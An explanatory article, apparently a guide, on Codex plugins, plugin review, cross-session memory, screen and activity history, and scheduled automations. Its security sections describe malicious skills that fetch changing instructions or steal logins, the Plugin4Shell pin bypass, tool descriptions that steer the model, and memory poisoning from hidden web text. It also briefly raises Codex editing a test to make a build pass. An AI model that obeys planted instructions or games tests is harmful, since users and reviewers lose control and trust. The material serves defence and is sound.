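Suppose the Continue button bug in Fieldnotes has a Jira ticket, FN-212. The developer has installed Atlassian Rovo, CircleCI and the small Fieldnotes plugin shown earlier. CircleCI is a service that builds and tests a project whenever someone pushes a change. The developer starts a thread and types: "Fix FN-212, check the CircleCI run and comment on the ticket." This example is invented, and the real plugins may divide the work into different tools, but the steps would be roughly these:

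| Step | Component | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the team's instructions for fixing bugs | The `fix-ticket` skill | None |
| 2. Read the ticket and its comments | Atlassian Rovo's connection to Jira | Sign in, if this is the first use |
| 3. Find the fault, edit the code and run the tests | Codex's own tools | Usually none |
| 4. Push the change to a new branch | Git, which Codex runs as a command | Approve the push |
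| 5. Read the result of the build | CircleCI's connection | Sign in, if this is the first use |
| 6. Comment on the ticket | Atlassian Rovo's connection to Jira | Approve the comment |
| 7. Report what changed | The model's final message | Review the diff |

Whether Codex asks for approval in steps 4 and 6 depends on the user's settings for actions with side effects. Installing a plugin doesn't change those settings. The user can also set rules for individual tools on an MCP server that comes with a plugin. For example, the user could let Codex search tickets without asking but require it to ask before using any other tool on that server.

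Step 5 is easy to get wrong because CircleCI needs several minutes to test the change. If Codex checks too early, the latest finished run may belong to an older commit and could have passed without the fix. Codex has to compare the commit in CircleCI's result with the one it pushed, which is why the Fieldnotes skill refers to "your commit".

If the build for the fix fails, Codex can read the log and try again. For example, an old test might expect the button to stay gray when the user returns to the first screen. Codex could make the build pass by changing the test or undoing the fix, but if the ticket is right, only changing the test makes sense. It's a good idea for Codex to check with the developer before changing a test to make a build pass.

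Codex repairs the code without help from the plugins. They save the developer from copying the ticket and build log into Codex and the result back into Jira. This saves only a modest amount of work on one ticket, but it also lets Codex finish the whole sequence while the developer does something else.

### Whose terms apply to the data

When Codex sends data through an app, that app's terms and privacy policy apply. In the example, Atlassian's terms cover the comment on FN-212, and CircleCI's cover the request for the build result. Codex then adds the ticket and the log to the thread and sends them to OpenAI's model with the rest of the prompt, so the user's agreement with OpenAI presumably applies to them as well. A company that allows its code to go to OpenAI may not have approved sending customer complaints from Jira.

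Codex can read only what the connected account allows. OpenAI says its Data plugin, for instance, analyzes business data with the account's existing permissions. If a developer's Jira account has access to a confidential project, Codex probably does too. In a company workspace, administrators control the underlying app permissions, and a plugin may not be available if they haven't enabled an app it requires.

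A plugin can also involve another company, because its developer may run the MCP server that passes requests to a service. The developer guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins* prohibit plugins that mainly work as unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Each submission must include a privacy policy that covers what data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long it is kept. Tools may not request the full conversation history or collect passwords, government identity numbers, protected health information or regulated payment card data.

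These rules apply to OpenAI's public directory. A plugin from a team's own marketplace doesn't go through the same review, so the team has to decide what its servers may receive.

Uninstalling a plugin doesn't necessarily end its connection to other services. It removes the package from Codex but leaves the plugin's apps installed in ChatGPT, where the user has to remove them separately. Someone who uninstalls Atlassian Rovo because of a privacy concern could leave the Jira connection in place.

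### One directory for ChatGPT and Codex

ChatGPT has had its own directory of apps, also based on MCP, since December 2025. When OpenAI merged the desktop apps in July 2026, it combined this directory with the Codex plugins and began calling everything in it a plugin. According to Manufact, another MCP company, a user now signs in to a service once and the connection works in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Previously, Codex users had to manage access tokens in a local configuration file. The new system is more convenient, but it means that a connection someone made to ask a quick question in a chat is also available to a coding agent.

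Since then, OpenAI has changed the package format. The October version of OpenAI's *Package your plugin* recommends a portable layout called Agent Plugins, which is meant to work in other companies' products too:

| Part | Earlier Codex layout | Portable layout |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | `.codex-plugin/plugin.json` | `plugin.json` in the main folder |
| Skills | Folder named in the manifest | Always `skills/` |
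| MCP servers | `.mcp.json` | `mcp.json`, with a connection type for each server |
| OpenAI's own settings | Throughout the manifest | One section of the manifest |

Older plugins still work, so the invented Fieldnotes plugin wouldn't need rewriting. If a plugin has both the old and new manifests, and the new one has a section for OpenAI's settings, OpenAI ignores the settings in the old one instead of merging the two. A developer who edits only the old file may therefore see no change.

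OpenAI also accepts manifests written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but OpenAI warns developers that approval in Anthropic's marketplace doesn't carry over.

The shared plugins can do more than the April plugins. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes some that respond to events, such as a change to a document or a reply in a discussion, and others that include an interactive app the user can open in full screen next to the conversation.

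### How OpenAI reviews plugins

Outside developers can now submit plugins to the shared directory. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, in its November version, describes a mixture of automated and human checks:

1. The developer verifies their identity, or that of their company, and uploads the plugin.
2. OpenAI's software checks the description and scans the skills.
3. If the plugin has an MCP server, the developer proves control of its web domain by publishing a code there. OpenAI then scans the server's tools.
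4. For an MCP server, the developer also supplies a test account, a video and eight test cases. In five of them the plugin should complete the task, and in three it shouldn't.
5. OpenAI's reviewers approve or reject the plugin. After approval, the developer decides when to publish it.

OpenAI's sample submission is a plugin for searching notes. Its positive cases include a request for notes about a product launch, and its negative cases include a request to transfer $100, which a notes plugin should not do.

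Each tool must also have labels that describe its effects. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* defines three. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only retrieves or computes information. `destructiveHint` marks one that can delete or overwrite data, or do something else that the user can't undo. `openWorldHint` marks one that can change something publicly visible on the internet. In the Jira example, `readOnlyHint` applies to the tool that reads FN-212 but not to the tool that adds a comment. The comment tool needs `openWorldHint` if the comments are publicly visible.

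Codex and ChatGPT can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. If a developer labels a deletion tool as read-only, the user may not be asked before it runs. OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels among the common reasons for rejection. Its guidelines also prohibit tool names such as `pick_me` and `official`, and descriptions that steer the model away from rival plugins. The model chooses tools partly by reading their descriptions, so a boast in one could work as an instruction.

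The skill scan checks for sensitive information, unnecessary requests for access and instructions that may conflict with safe or expected behavior. Plugins that contain only skills don't need the test cases or the video. This exemption makes sense for a plugin like Fieldnotes, but a skill can include scripts, and even a text-only skill can contain instructions for an agent to run commands.

OpenAI has made plugins easier to update. In August, a developer who changed the description of a tool had to submit a new version for review. By November, OpenAI was scanning published MCP servers every day and publishing eligible changes that passed automated checks. If a scan flags a change, OpenAI keeps using the approved description of an existing tool and holds back any new tool. The developer can fix the problem or appeal to the review team. Changes to skills still require a new upload.

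This is convenient for honest developers, but it means OpenAI's staff no longer look at every change. The scans also focus on the tools' descriptions and other metadata. A remote server could keep the same description and start returning different data, and OpenAI doesn't describe a check that would reliably catch this.

OpenAI is stricter about code that runs on the user's own computer. It doesn't allow hooks in the public directory, and it normally accepts only MCP servers that it can reach at a public address. Developers whose plugins need a local server have to arrange that with OpenAI separately.

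### Malicious and careless plugins

Reviewers examine a plugin on one day, but users run it on many later ones. The best-documented attacks exploit that gap.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reconstructs a test that a security company ran in June. The company wrote a harmless-looking skill that sent the agent to a web address for further instructions. The skill passed every check and got into popular marketplaces. The company advertised it, then changed what was at the address. The skill file stayed as the reviewers had seen it, so scanning it again wouldn't have detected the change. Hoppe notes that the company sells security products, and he separates its statements from what he could confirm in public GitHub records. He described the attack as still live in late September.

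OpenAI's review would stop some versions of this. OpenAI keeps a fixed copy of each approved skill, so the developer can't quietly edit the text. But if the skill links to a web page, that page can still change. It's unclear whether OpenAI's scan would reject a skill for fetching outside instructions, and OpenAI hasn't published how many bad skills its scans catch or miss.

Criminals have used a similar delay. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on research published in August by the security company Zenity Labs. Attackers copied existing skills and later added code that stole login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure doesn't show how many people lost their login details, since some users may have downloaded a copy before it turned malicious, or never run it. Nor does it measure the risk in OpenAI's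 directory.

A common defense is to pin a plugin to a version that someone has checked. Git gives every commit an identifier, called a hash, that depends on the commit's contents. A marketplace can list that hash so that users always get the same code. In September, AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that broke this protection in Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the owner of a plugin's repository could name a branch after the pinned hash. The agents then fetched the code on that branch, while the pin still appeared to work. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents never checked that the code they received matched the commit they had requested.

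An attacker could use the flaw only if they controlled the plugin's repository. But people do lose control of their GitHub accounts, and pinning is supposed to protect users when that happens. Trent classes the flaw as zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to do anything to trigger it. Digital Matters names Codex 0.146.0 and Claude Code 2.1.179 in connection with the fix, so people who use marketplaces with pinned plugins should have at least those versions.

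Codex can install plugins from package registries such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It downloads each package without running any installation scripts, where attackers have often hidden malware.

Marketplaces inside code repositories need more care because OpenAI hasn't reviewed them. According to Vaughan, the catalog file can mark a plugin for automatic installation when Codex opens the project. Codex still needs the user's approval to run the plugin's hooks, but the plugin's skills are available as soon as it is installed. The file `.agents/plugins/marketplace.json` is worth reading before opening a stranger's project in Codex, since it shows what comes with the project.

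## Memory across sessions

The April update added a preview of memory to the Codex desktop app. With memory turned on, Codex writes notes about earlier threads and can read them in later ones. Otherwise, a new thread normally starts without the history of earlier ones. If a developer told Codex on Monday to use pnpm instead of npm, Codex may well use npm again on Wednesday. Both programs install a project's JavaScript packages, and mixing them can leave the project with two conflicting lists of package versions.

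According to Vaughan's *Memory Lifecycle Management* (2026), the command-line tool already had memory before the announcement, starting in version 0.100.0 with a simple store of notes. OpenAI publishes that tool's source code, so outsiders can trace how it handles memories in much more detail than they can trace how the computer-use plugin handles clicks.

### From a correction to a memory file

Suppose the developer of Fieldnotes, the invented note-taking app, is adding questions and answers to the pricing page on its website. Codex runs `npm install`, the developer replies "use pnpm, not npm", and Codex switches. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the README for the memory code in the Codex repository, describes how Codex processed such a thread as of late April:

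1. The developer leaves the thread idle. Codex waits for a while, so that it doesn't summarize unfinished work.
2. The developer starts another thread. This triggers the memory process, which runs in the background and looks for idle threads that aren't too old.
3. Codex cuts the record of the first thread down to the parts that might matter and sends them to a model. The model returns a detailed memory and a short summary, or nothing if it finds nothing useful.
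4. Codex removes secrets, such as passwords, from the model's output and saves the result in a local database.
5. An agent merges the memories from many threads into a small set of text files.

The second thread begins before Codex has processed the first, so it probably starts without the correction. The developer may have to say "use pnpm" once more before the memory takes effect. OpenAI's *Memories*, the manual page for the feature, warns that memories may not update as soon as a thread ends.

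Codex can extract memories from several threads at once, but it runs only one merge at a time, because two agents editing the same notes could overwrite each other's work. To choose which memories to merge, it leaves out those it hasn't used for a set number of days and ranks the rest by how often, then how recently, it has used them. It then uses Git to compare the selected material with the previous version, and starts the merging agent only if something has changed. The agent has no network access and can write only to local files.

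A user published the instructions for this agent in April as *Memory Writing Agent*. In the run the user captured, the agent had memories from 30 threads, and only one of them was new. OpenAI instructs the agent to save only what the threads support and is likely to be useful again, and to prioritize anything that saves the user from repeating an instruction. The agent can also turn a procedure that worked into a skill.

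For corrections, OpenAI prescribes a format that keeps the user's own words. The pnpm correction might produce this entry, which is invented and shorter than a real one:

```
# Task Group: Fieldnotes website
applies_to: cwd=~/code/fieldnotes-site

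## Task 1: Add questions and answers to the pricing page
### keywords
- pnpm, npm, install, pricing page

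## User preferences
- when installing packages, the user corrected: "use pnpm, not npm"
  -> use pnpm for every package command in this project [Task 1]
```

The `cwd` is the folder where Codex was working. Recording it limits the memory to this website, since the developer may use npm elsewhere. The quotation makes it possible to check later what the developer asked for. OpenAI's example of a bad entry is "the user prefers evidence-backed debugging", which replaces a specific request with a vague description.

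### How a later thread finds it

The entry goes into `MEMORY.md`, the main notes file. The most useful points should also appear in a shorter file, `memory_summary.md`, which Codex adds to the instructions of each new thread that uses memory. Vaughan's *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026) gives this summary's length as 5,000 tokens.

Suppose the developer next asks for a date picker on the website's signup form, and adding it requires a new package. Under an early version of the retrieval instructions, in OpenAI's *Update read_path prompt*, Codex should pick a few keywords from the request and the summary, such as the website's name, and search `MEMORY.md` for them. It can also open any skill or earlier thread's summary that an entry refers to. It should then find the correction and install the package with pnpm. At the end of its reply, it should list the memory files and line numbers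 it used, so the developer can see where the decision came from.

The search matches words, not similar meanings, so a search for "install" would miss an entry that only had the phrase "adding dependencies". Each task therefore has its own list of keywords.

Codex also doesn't search its notes for every request. Under the early instructions, it may skip memory for trivial ones, such as a one-line change. That saves time on a typo, but installing a package can look trivial too. If the correction is in `MEMORY.md` but not in the summary, Codex might run npm without seeing it. Explicitly asking Codex to remember the rule is safer, because it should then edit both files itself instead of leaving the updates to the background process.

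### Memories, AGENTS.md and thread history

The best place for the pnpm rule is still AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions. OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance there or in other project documentation, and to treat memories only as a "helpful local recall layer". Codex loads AGENTS.md when a thread starts, so the rule doesn't depend on a search. The developer's colleagues also get the file, while the memories stay on the developer's computer.

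| | Thread history | Memories | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The user and Codex, as they work | Codex, mostly in the background | Usually a person |
| What it contains | Messages and tool calls, until Codex compacts them | Selected points from earlier threads | Standing instructions |
| Where it applies | One thread | Later threads on the same computer | Every copy of the project |
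| When Codex reads it | At every step | The summary at the start, the rest when it searches | At the start of a thread |
| Example | "Make that button green" | A test that often fails for no good reason | "Use pnpm, not npm" |

AGENTS.md takes up space in every prompt, so it shouldn't contain everything the team has learned. Teaching slides from UT Austin suggest keeping the current rules in AGENTS.md and the reasons behind particular decisions in a separate file that the agent can search. One entry in that file explains why the obvious repair to a build script doesn't work, which an agent needs to know only when it is about to try that repair. The slides also say that notes about unfinished work should expire when the task ends, except for any lesson that should change future work. Codex's memories are also suited to knowledge that the agent needs only occasionally.

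ChatGPT has its own memory. When OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for business customers in June, the company noted in its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes that the change didn't affect Codex memory. Someone who had told ChatGPT about pnpm in an ordinary chat therefore couldn't assume that Codex would know.

### Defaults and controls

Memory is off by default. Users turn it on in the app's settings or by adding `memories = true` to the `[features]` section of Codex's configuration file. The manual page lists several finer controls:

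| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| `/memories` | Lets the user decide whether the current thread can use memories and whether Codex can make new ones from it |
| `use_memories` | Adds existing memories to future threads |
| `generate_memories` | Allows Codex to make memories from new threads |
| `disable_on_external_context` | Keeps threads that used outside content out of memory generation |
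| `min_rate_limit_remaining_percent` | Stops memory generation when the user's remaining allowance is low |
| `extract_model` and `consolidation_model` | Choose the models that extract and merge memories |

The setting for outside content covers threads that used web search, tool search or MCP tools. OpenAI added an early form of it in March 2026 to block memories from what it called "polluted" threads. Without such a block, text an attacker hid on a web page could end up in the notes and influence later threads. OpenAI also instructs the merging agent to treat third-party content as data, not instructions, but a model can fail to follow that rule.

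In the earlier example of Jira ticket FN-212, Codex read the ticket through an MCP server, so the setting would exclude the whole thread, including any corrections the developer typed. Computer use would presumably have the same effect, because its tools also come from an MCP server. A developer who turns the setting on and uses plugins all day may get very few memories. This matters much less if the important rules are in AGENTS.md.

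The command-line tool also has an option to delete all memories. According to Jishuzhan's *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现* ("How Codex's three memory options implement long-term memory"), it clears the database and the memory files but doesn't delete the old threads or turn the feature off. Users who want no new memories have to change that setting separately.

Codex stores its memory files in `~/.codex/memories/`, where the user can read them. OpenAI recommends reviewing them before sharing the Codex folder, because the automatic removal of secrets may miss some. It also advises against relying mainly on manual edits to control memory, because Codex generates the files and may rewrite them.

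### Stale and wrong memories

Suppose the Fieldnotes team later replaces pnpm with Bun, another program that installs packages. The correction is now out of date, and an agent that follows it will create conflicting package lists again.

Vaughan argues that Codex handles such reversals badly. In his example, a team moves from REST to gRPC, two ways for programs to exchange requests, and the old memory stays next to the new one, where Codex may find it first. He also complains that memories have no rating for importance, so a passing note about a bug counts as much as a major design decision. OpenAI's README supports part of this, since it describes a ranking based only on use and age. But the instructions for the merging agent address both complaints. The agent should usually prefer newer, confirmed evidence, put the most useful material near the top, and record uncertainty if it can't resolve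 a conflict. How well this works depends largely on whether the model notices that two memories disagree.

Codex can still catch the mistake when it retrieves the memory. OpenAI's retrieval instructions describe memory as "guidance, not truth". If a memory conflicts with the project's files, a tool's output or what the user says, Codex should follow the current information and correct the memory. In this case, a quick look at the project folder would reveal the mistake, because the folder would contain Bun's lock file (its record of exact package versions) instead of pnpm's.

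Other facts take longer to check. In February, developer Andi Liu changed the retrieval instructions so that Codex weighs how likely a fact is to have changed against the effort of verifying it. The change appears in *Agent IDE* (2026), someone else's adapted copy of the Codex repository. Codex can quickly check the name of a lock file, but it may have no easy way to confirm which colleague approves releases. In that case, it can answer and say that the information comes from an older memory. When Codex finds that a stored detail is stale, it must also correct `MEMORY.md` in the same turn so that the error doesn't carry over to the next thread.

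Some memories are wrong from the start. If pnpm breaks one afternoon and the developer writes "use npm for now", Codex could save a temporary workaround as a lasting preference. OpenAI warns the merging agent against giving too much weight to one-off impressions, exploratory discussion and the assistant's own proposals. The warning about proposals is especially useful because Codex might suggest a design that the developer ignores, then find it in the record months later and treat it as a decision.

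According to Vaughan, Codex drops a memory after 30 days without use, which he calls a "blunt instrument". Notes on a job that the team does once a year would be gone long before anyone needed them. However, when a thread drops out of the selection, the merging agent should delete only the points that no remaining thread supports, so a preference that the developer has repeated in several threads is likely to last longer than one mentioned once.

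It is harder to say how much memory improves Codex's work. OpenAI says it wants later agents to need fewer instructions, tool calls and reasoning tokens. Liu's change refers to "staleness eval work", which shows that someone was testing for stale memories, but it includes no results that would show how often they cause mistakes. A good test would give Codex the same requests in the same project with memory on and off, then count the corrections, errors and tokens. Users can try a rough version with `/memories`. The drawbacks are easier to see. The summary takes up part of each prompt, and the background work uses some of the user's allowance.

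### Chronicle and the screen

Ordinary memories can contain only what came up in a thread. On April 20, four days after the main update, OpenAI released Chronicle, which also made memories from the user's screen. Chronicle was meant to help Codex understand what a user meant by "this" error or a project from two weeks ago, according to OpenAI's description in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases Codex ‘Chronicle’ feature for enhancing context, here’s how it works*.

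According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the app captured the screen and saved the pictures temporarily on the Mac. It periodically started a short-lived Codex session to summarize recent activity. That session could use selected screenshots, text extracted from them by recognition software, capture times and local file paths. OpenAI's servers processed this material, and the app saved the resulting notes on the Mac in Markdown, a plain-text format. If a note mentioned a Slack discussion or a document, Codex could open the original instead of relying on the note.

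While Chronicle was running, it deleted captures more than six hours old. OpenAI said it didn't keep screenshots on its servers after processing them, unless the law required it to, and didn't use them for training. The notes, however, remained on the Mac unencrypted, and other programs could read them. When Codex used a note in a later thread, OpenAI could use that content to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed it.

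OpenAI warned that Chronicle's background agents used up rate limits quickly, though it didn't give a figure. Users could run the agents on a smaller model, such as GPT-5.4 mini, or pause Chronicle from the menu bar. OpenAI recommended pausing it before meetings and while viewing sensitive material.

Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) compared Chronicle to Recall, a Windows feature that takes snapshots of the screen and makes them searchable. Privacy and security researchers had strongly criticized Recall when Microsoft first presented it. Chronicle raises somewhat different concerns because it deleted its pictures after a few hours and kept only text, while Recall builds up a collection of pictures. But Chronicle sent screenshots to OpenAI, whereas Microsoft promises that Recall's data stays on the computer.

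### Computer History

OpenAI replaced Chronicle on August 13 with Computer History, a feature of the ChatGPT desktop app for macOS. Both ChatGPT and Codex can use it. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system instead of just renaming it. The main change is that it records what the user does in an app instead of taking pictures of the screen. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, gives a detailed account of how it works, which makes a comparison possible:

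| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Screenshots | Clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, app switches and context from the macOS accessibility system |
| What it leaves out | Microphone and system audio | Screenshots, screen recordings, microphone and system audio, private browsing |
| Temporary files | Deletes them after six hours while running | Keeps them for up to 48 hours |
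| Lasting files | Unencrypted Markdown | Unencrypted Markdown |
| Plans | Pro | Pro, Business and Enterprise |
| Use of the allowance | Heavy | Lower than Chronicle, according to OpenAI |

Computer History is off by default and requires Memories to be on. Pro users can enable it themselves. In a Business or Enterprise workspace, an administrator has to allow it before each member can choose whether to use it. People who use Codex with an API key or through Amazon Bedrock can't use it. OpenAI initially excluded the EEA, Switzerland and the UK but added them a week later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

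A reviewer tried the feature while writing MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*. Every ten minutes, the app added a short summary of his work to a timeline, with icons for the apps he had used. Each summary had an underlying Markdown file. The one he examined described him editing the review in the writing app Obsidian, looking up OpenAI's documentation in Safari and exchanging messages with a colleague. It also recorded that he had prepared a screenshot for upload, but that there was no sign the upload had finished.

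ChatGPT correctly answered his questions about what he had worked on that day. He then asked Codex to send a draft of the review to the colleague. Codex used computer use to find the file and drop it into their conversation in Messages, as he had wanted, while Apple's Siri pasted the draft into the message as a long block of text. He had used the feature for only a few hours and considered these tests too contrived to show its real value. He was more interested in asking Codex to turn something he had just done into a skill. Some timeline entries include unprompted suggestions for skills or automations like this.

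### Privacy of the remembered data

Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* calls Computer History "its own little keylogger". That is a fair description of the recording, but keyloggers usually work in secret. Users turn Computer History on themselves, choose which apps and websites to include, and can pause it from the menu bar. The MacStories reviewer began by excluding his password managers. That keeps out what he does inside those apps, but a user may type private information almost anywhere.

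Leaving out screenshots removes other things visible on the screen, such as a photograph or someone else's document, but keeps the content of the user's own work. A record of typing could also include a message that the user wrote and then deleted, which an occasional screenshot might miss. These records also grow quickly. Forensic researchers cited in Kaspersky's *Dear diary* recorded about 3,500 events in two hours of normal use, or roughly one every two seconds. The memory file that MacStories examined had almost 700 words for ten minutes of work. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce more than 30,000 words.

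The raw events, which last only two days, are better protected than the summaries, which stay until the user deletes them. The events are in a part of the Mac that only the ChatGPT app, or an app with the user's permission, can open. The summaries are in an ordinary folder named `skysight`, which suggests that the team behind Sky had a part in the feature. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that any program running under the same macOS account could read the summaries. Encrypting the whole disk doesn't solve this, because it protects the files from someone who steals a switched-off Mac, not from a malicious program that is already running.

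The app sends the events to OpenAI's servers, where a temporary Codex session summarizes them. OpenAI says it doesn't use the events for training, and doesn't keep them afterward unless the law requires it to. But when a later conversation draws on a memory, the relevant summary and events can become part of that conversation, which OpenAI may use for training if the user's settings permit it. Users who want to keep this material out of training can check that setting before turning on Computer History.

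Other people's privacy is harder to protect, because only the user gives consent in the app. The file from MacStories includes the name of the colleague who was messaging the reviewer. OpenAI tells users to turn the feature off during conversations unless the other people have expressly agreed, but users have to remember to do this every time. The reviewer doubted that many people would bother, even though it takes only a click. Excluding Messages, Mail and similar apps from the start is more reliable, but it makes the history less complete.

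Users can delete a single entry, everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the whole history. A deleted detail may remain in the history of any conversation where ChatGPT or Codex already used the entry. The merging agent could also have copied it into `MEMORY.md`, since OpenAI's April code already allowed for memory files from add-on features such as Chronicle. Anyone who has recorded something sensitive may want to check both places after deleting the entry.

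## Scheduled work and suggested tasks

Codex can use its memories only after a thread starts. A user or an automation can start one, and since the April update Codex can also propose work that nobody has requested.

### Fresh runs and returning threads

Before the update, an automation consisted of a prompt, a schedule and any skills the job needed, according to *Codex CLI Automations and Scheduled Tasks* (2026). At the scheduled time, Codex started a new thread with the prompt and put its findings in Triage, an inbox in the app's sidebar. OpenAI staff used automations to sort new bug reports, summarize failed builds, prepare release briefs and look for bugs (*Mastering the Codex Desktop App*, 2026).

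The update added thread automations, which OpenAI's manual page *Automations* describes as recurring wake-up calls for one thread. jxnl.co's *Two kinds of scheduled work in Codex* (2026) suggests using them when the next run needs the earlier conversation, and using the older kind of automation when it doesn't. For example, watching a pull request calls for a thread automation because Codex has to know which comments it has already dealt with, while a morning summary of email and calendar can use the older kind. The older kind is also better for a job that covers several projects.

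Users can set up either kind by describing the job in a thread. Codex drafts the prompt, picks the type and can change the timing later. It can also schedule future work for itself, presumably through an ordinary tool call. *Codex Tool Reference* (2026), a snapshot of a ChatGPT Work session from August 31, lists five automation tools among the 232 available to the agent. OpenAI hasn't explained how the model chooses a time. If a build usually takes 20 minutes, Codex should wait about that long before checking it again, but there are no published figures on how well it judges such waits.

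### One run of a thread automation

Suppose Codex has fixed FN-212, the Fieldnotes bug from the plugin example, and opened a pull request. In the same thread, the developer asks Codex to check the pull request every 30 minutes, fix whatever the reviewers point out, and stop once someone merges it. One run would go roughly like this:

1. **Trigger.** After 30 minutes, the app starts a new turn in the thread with the saved instructions.
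2. **Context.** The model receives the thread's history, or a compacted version of it. From this it knows which pull request to check and what it has already changed.
3. **Work.** Codex finds a new comment asking for a test. It writes the test, runs it and pushes the change.
4. **Report.** Codex adds a message to the thread saying what it did.
5. **Next appointment.** The pull request is still open, so Codex will return in 30 minutes. If someone had merged it, the automation would end.

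The saved instructions have to make sense on every run, even days later. OpenAI advises users to specify what Codex should do each time, what is worth reporting, and when it should stop or ask for help. Without a stopping condition, Codex could keep checking a pull request after someone has merged it.

### While nobody is at the computer

A local automation tied to a project needs the Codex app to be running and the project folder to be on the disk. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a short tutorial from the week after the update, adds that the laptop should be awake. The app has a "Prevent sleep while running" setting, but OpenAI describes it as helping with long tasks, so it may not keep the computer awake between runs.

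In a Git project, an automation can work in the project folder or in its own worktree. Frequent runs can leave many worktrees behind, so OpenAI recommends archiving old runs.

An automation inherits the user's default sandbox settings, which matter more when nobody is there to correct a mistake:

| Sandbox setting | What an unattended run can do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files. Tool calls fail if they need to change files, use the network or work with other apps |
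| Workspace-write | Also edit files in the project. Calls that need other files, the network or other apps still fail |
| Full access | Change files, run commands and use the network without asking |

Under the middle setting, Codex could write the test for FN-212 but not push it, because pushing requires network access. The developer can add a rule that allows just the push command, which is much safer than switching to full access.

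If Codex needs approval and nobody is there, what happens depends on the approval policy. As of May, automations used the policy "never" wherever the organization allowed it, which means Codex doesn't ask for approval. The blocked call fails, and the model has to find another way or report that it couldn't finish. If an administrator has ruled out "never", the automation uses the approval mode the user selected, so it may stop and wait. The app then sends a notification by default. OpenAI later fixed a problem so that scheduled automations use the selected mode, which probably makes waiting more common. Auto-review, in which a second model decides on eligible requests, can avoid some of these stops.

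Runs count against the plan's allowance even if they find nothing. Suppose a thread with 50,000 tokens of history checks a pull request every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. Each check needs at least two calls to the model, one to request the pull request's status and one to read it, so the checks would send about 4.8 million tokens a day. Much of that is repeated input, which can be cheaper, but checking hourly would still halve the total. A standalone automation starts with a short prompt instead of the thread's history, so it avoids sending most of these tokens.

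### Drift and repeated errors

A long thread gives Codex useful context, but that context becomes less reliable as the thread grows. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex may compact the history repeatedly during a long task, so the model can end up working from a summary of a summary. If a developer says on Monday not to touch the payment code, that instruction might be missing by Thursday. Such limits are safer in the automation's saved prompt or in AGENTS.md.

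A mistake can also carry over from one run to the next. If Codex wrongly decides that a failing test is unreliable, later runs in the same thread will have that conclusion in their history and may keep ignoring the test. A run in a new thread doesn't inherit the conclusion, but it may well make the same mistake from the same prompt.

Errors are hardest to notice when a run reports nothing. Codex automatically archives standalone runs with nothing to report, which keeps Triage short, but a run that missed a serious bug looks the same as one that correctly found none. OpenAI recommends testing the prompt in an ordinary thread first and reviewing the first few scheduled results. Occasionally opening an archived run would also help, especially if the automation has reported nothing for a long time.

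In one of OpenAI's sample automations, Codex reads the records of recent sessions every day and updates any of the user's personal skills that have caused problems. This could spare the user a lot of repeated correction, but a bad edit would affect every later thread that uses the skill.

### Scheduled tasks in the present ChatGPT app

ChatGPT has a separate system with a similar name. OpenAI introduced its Scheduled page on June 17, 2026, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, and 9to5Mac reported that the new tasks would replace Pulse, ChatGPT's earlier proactive feature. *ChatGPT Work and the Codex Unification* describes the tasks in ChatGPT Work as the April Codex system extended to other kinds of work. The two systems may share some software, but OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November, says that Codex still uses separate automations.

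| | Codex automations | ChatGPT scheduled tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a run | A schedule | A schedule, or an event in Gmail, Slack or GitHub |
| Shortest regular interval | Minutes, for thread automations | One hour on paid plans, one day on Free |
| Where it runs | On the user's computer, for local projects | In the cloud, or on the computer if it needs local files |
| If it needs approval | Depends on the approval policy | Pauses until the user reviews the request |

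ChatGPT limits active tasks to 3 on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise. Tasks that respond to events need a paid plan above Go and run in Work. A user's event tasks can run up to 30 times an hour in total. An event task is probably better than having Codex check 48 times a day for someone who only wants to hear about new activity on a pull request. A Codex automation suits fixing the code in a local project better.

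OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends doing a job once in a chat, correcting the result, and then scheduling it from the same chat. In its example, the task uses Google Calendar and Gmail to prepare a brief for each of the day's meetings, and the scheduled version is not allowed to send messages or change events. That restriction is worth copying, because sending a client a bad email is worse than losing a few minutes to a bad brief.

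### From open comments to a list of tasks

In April, OpenAI added suggestions, which let Codex propose tasks, whereas an automation runs a task the user has already chosen. Codex draws on the user's projects, connected plugins and memory to suggest how to start the day or where to resume an old project. In OpenAI's example, Codex finds open comments in Google Docs that need the user's attention, looks for relevant information in Slack, Notion and the codebase, and returns a prioritized list.

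Suppose the Fieldnotes developer has three open comments in a document that announces the next release. The details here are invented:

| Comment in Google Docs | What Codex finds elsewhere | Suggested task |
|---|---|---|
| "Can we say that notes sync offline?" | The code syncs only with a connection. Notion gives Thursday as the release date | 1. Correct the claim before Thursday |
| "Is PDF export in this release?" | In Slack, the team agreed yesterday to postpone it | 2. Reply and remove the paragraph |
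| "Typo in the last line" | Nothing relevant | 3. Fix the typo |

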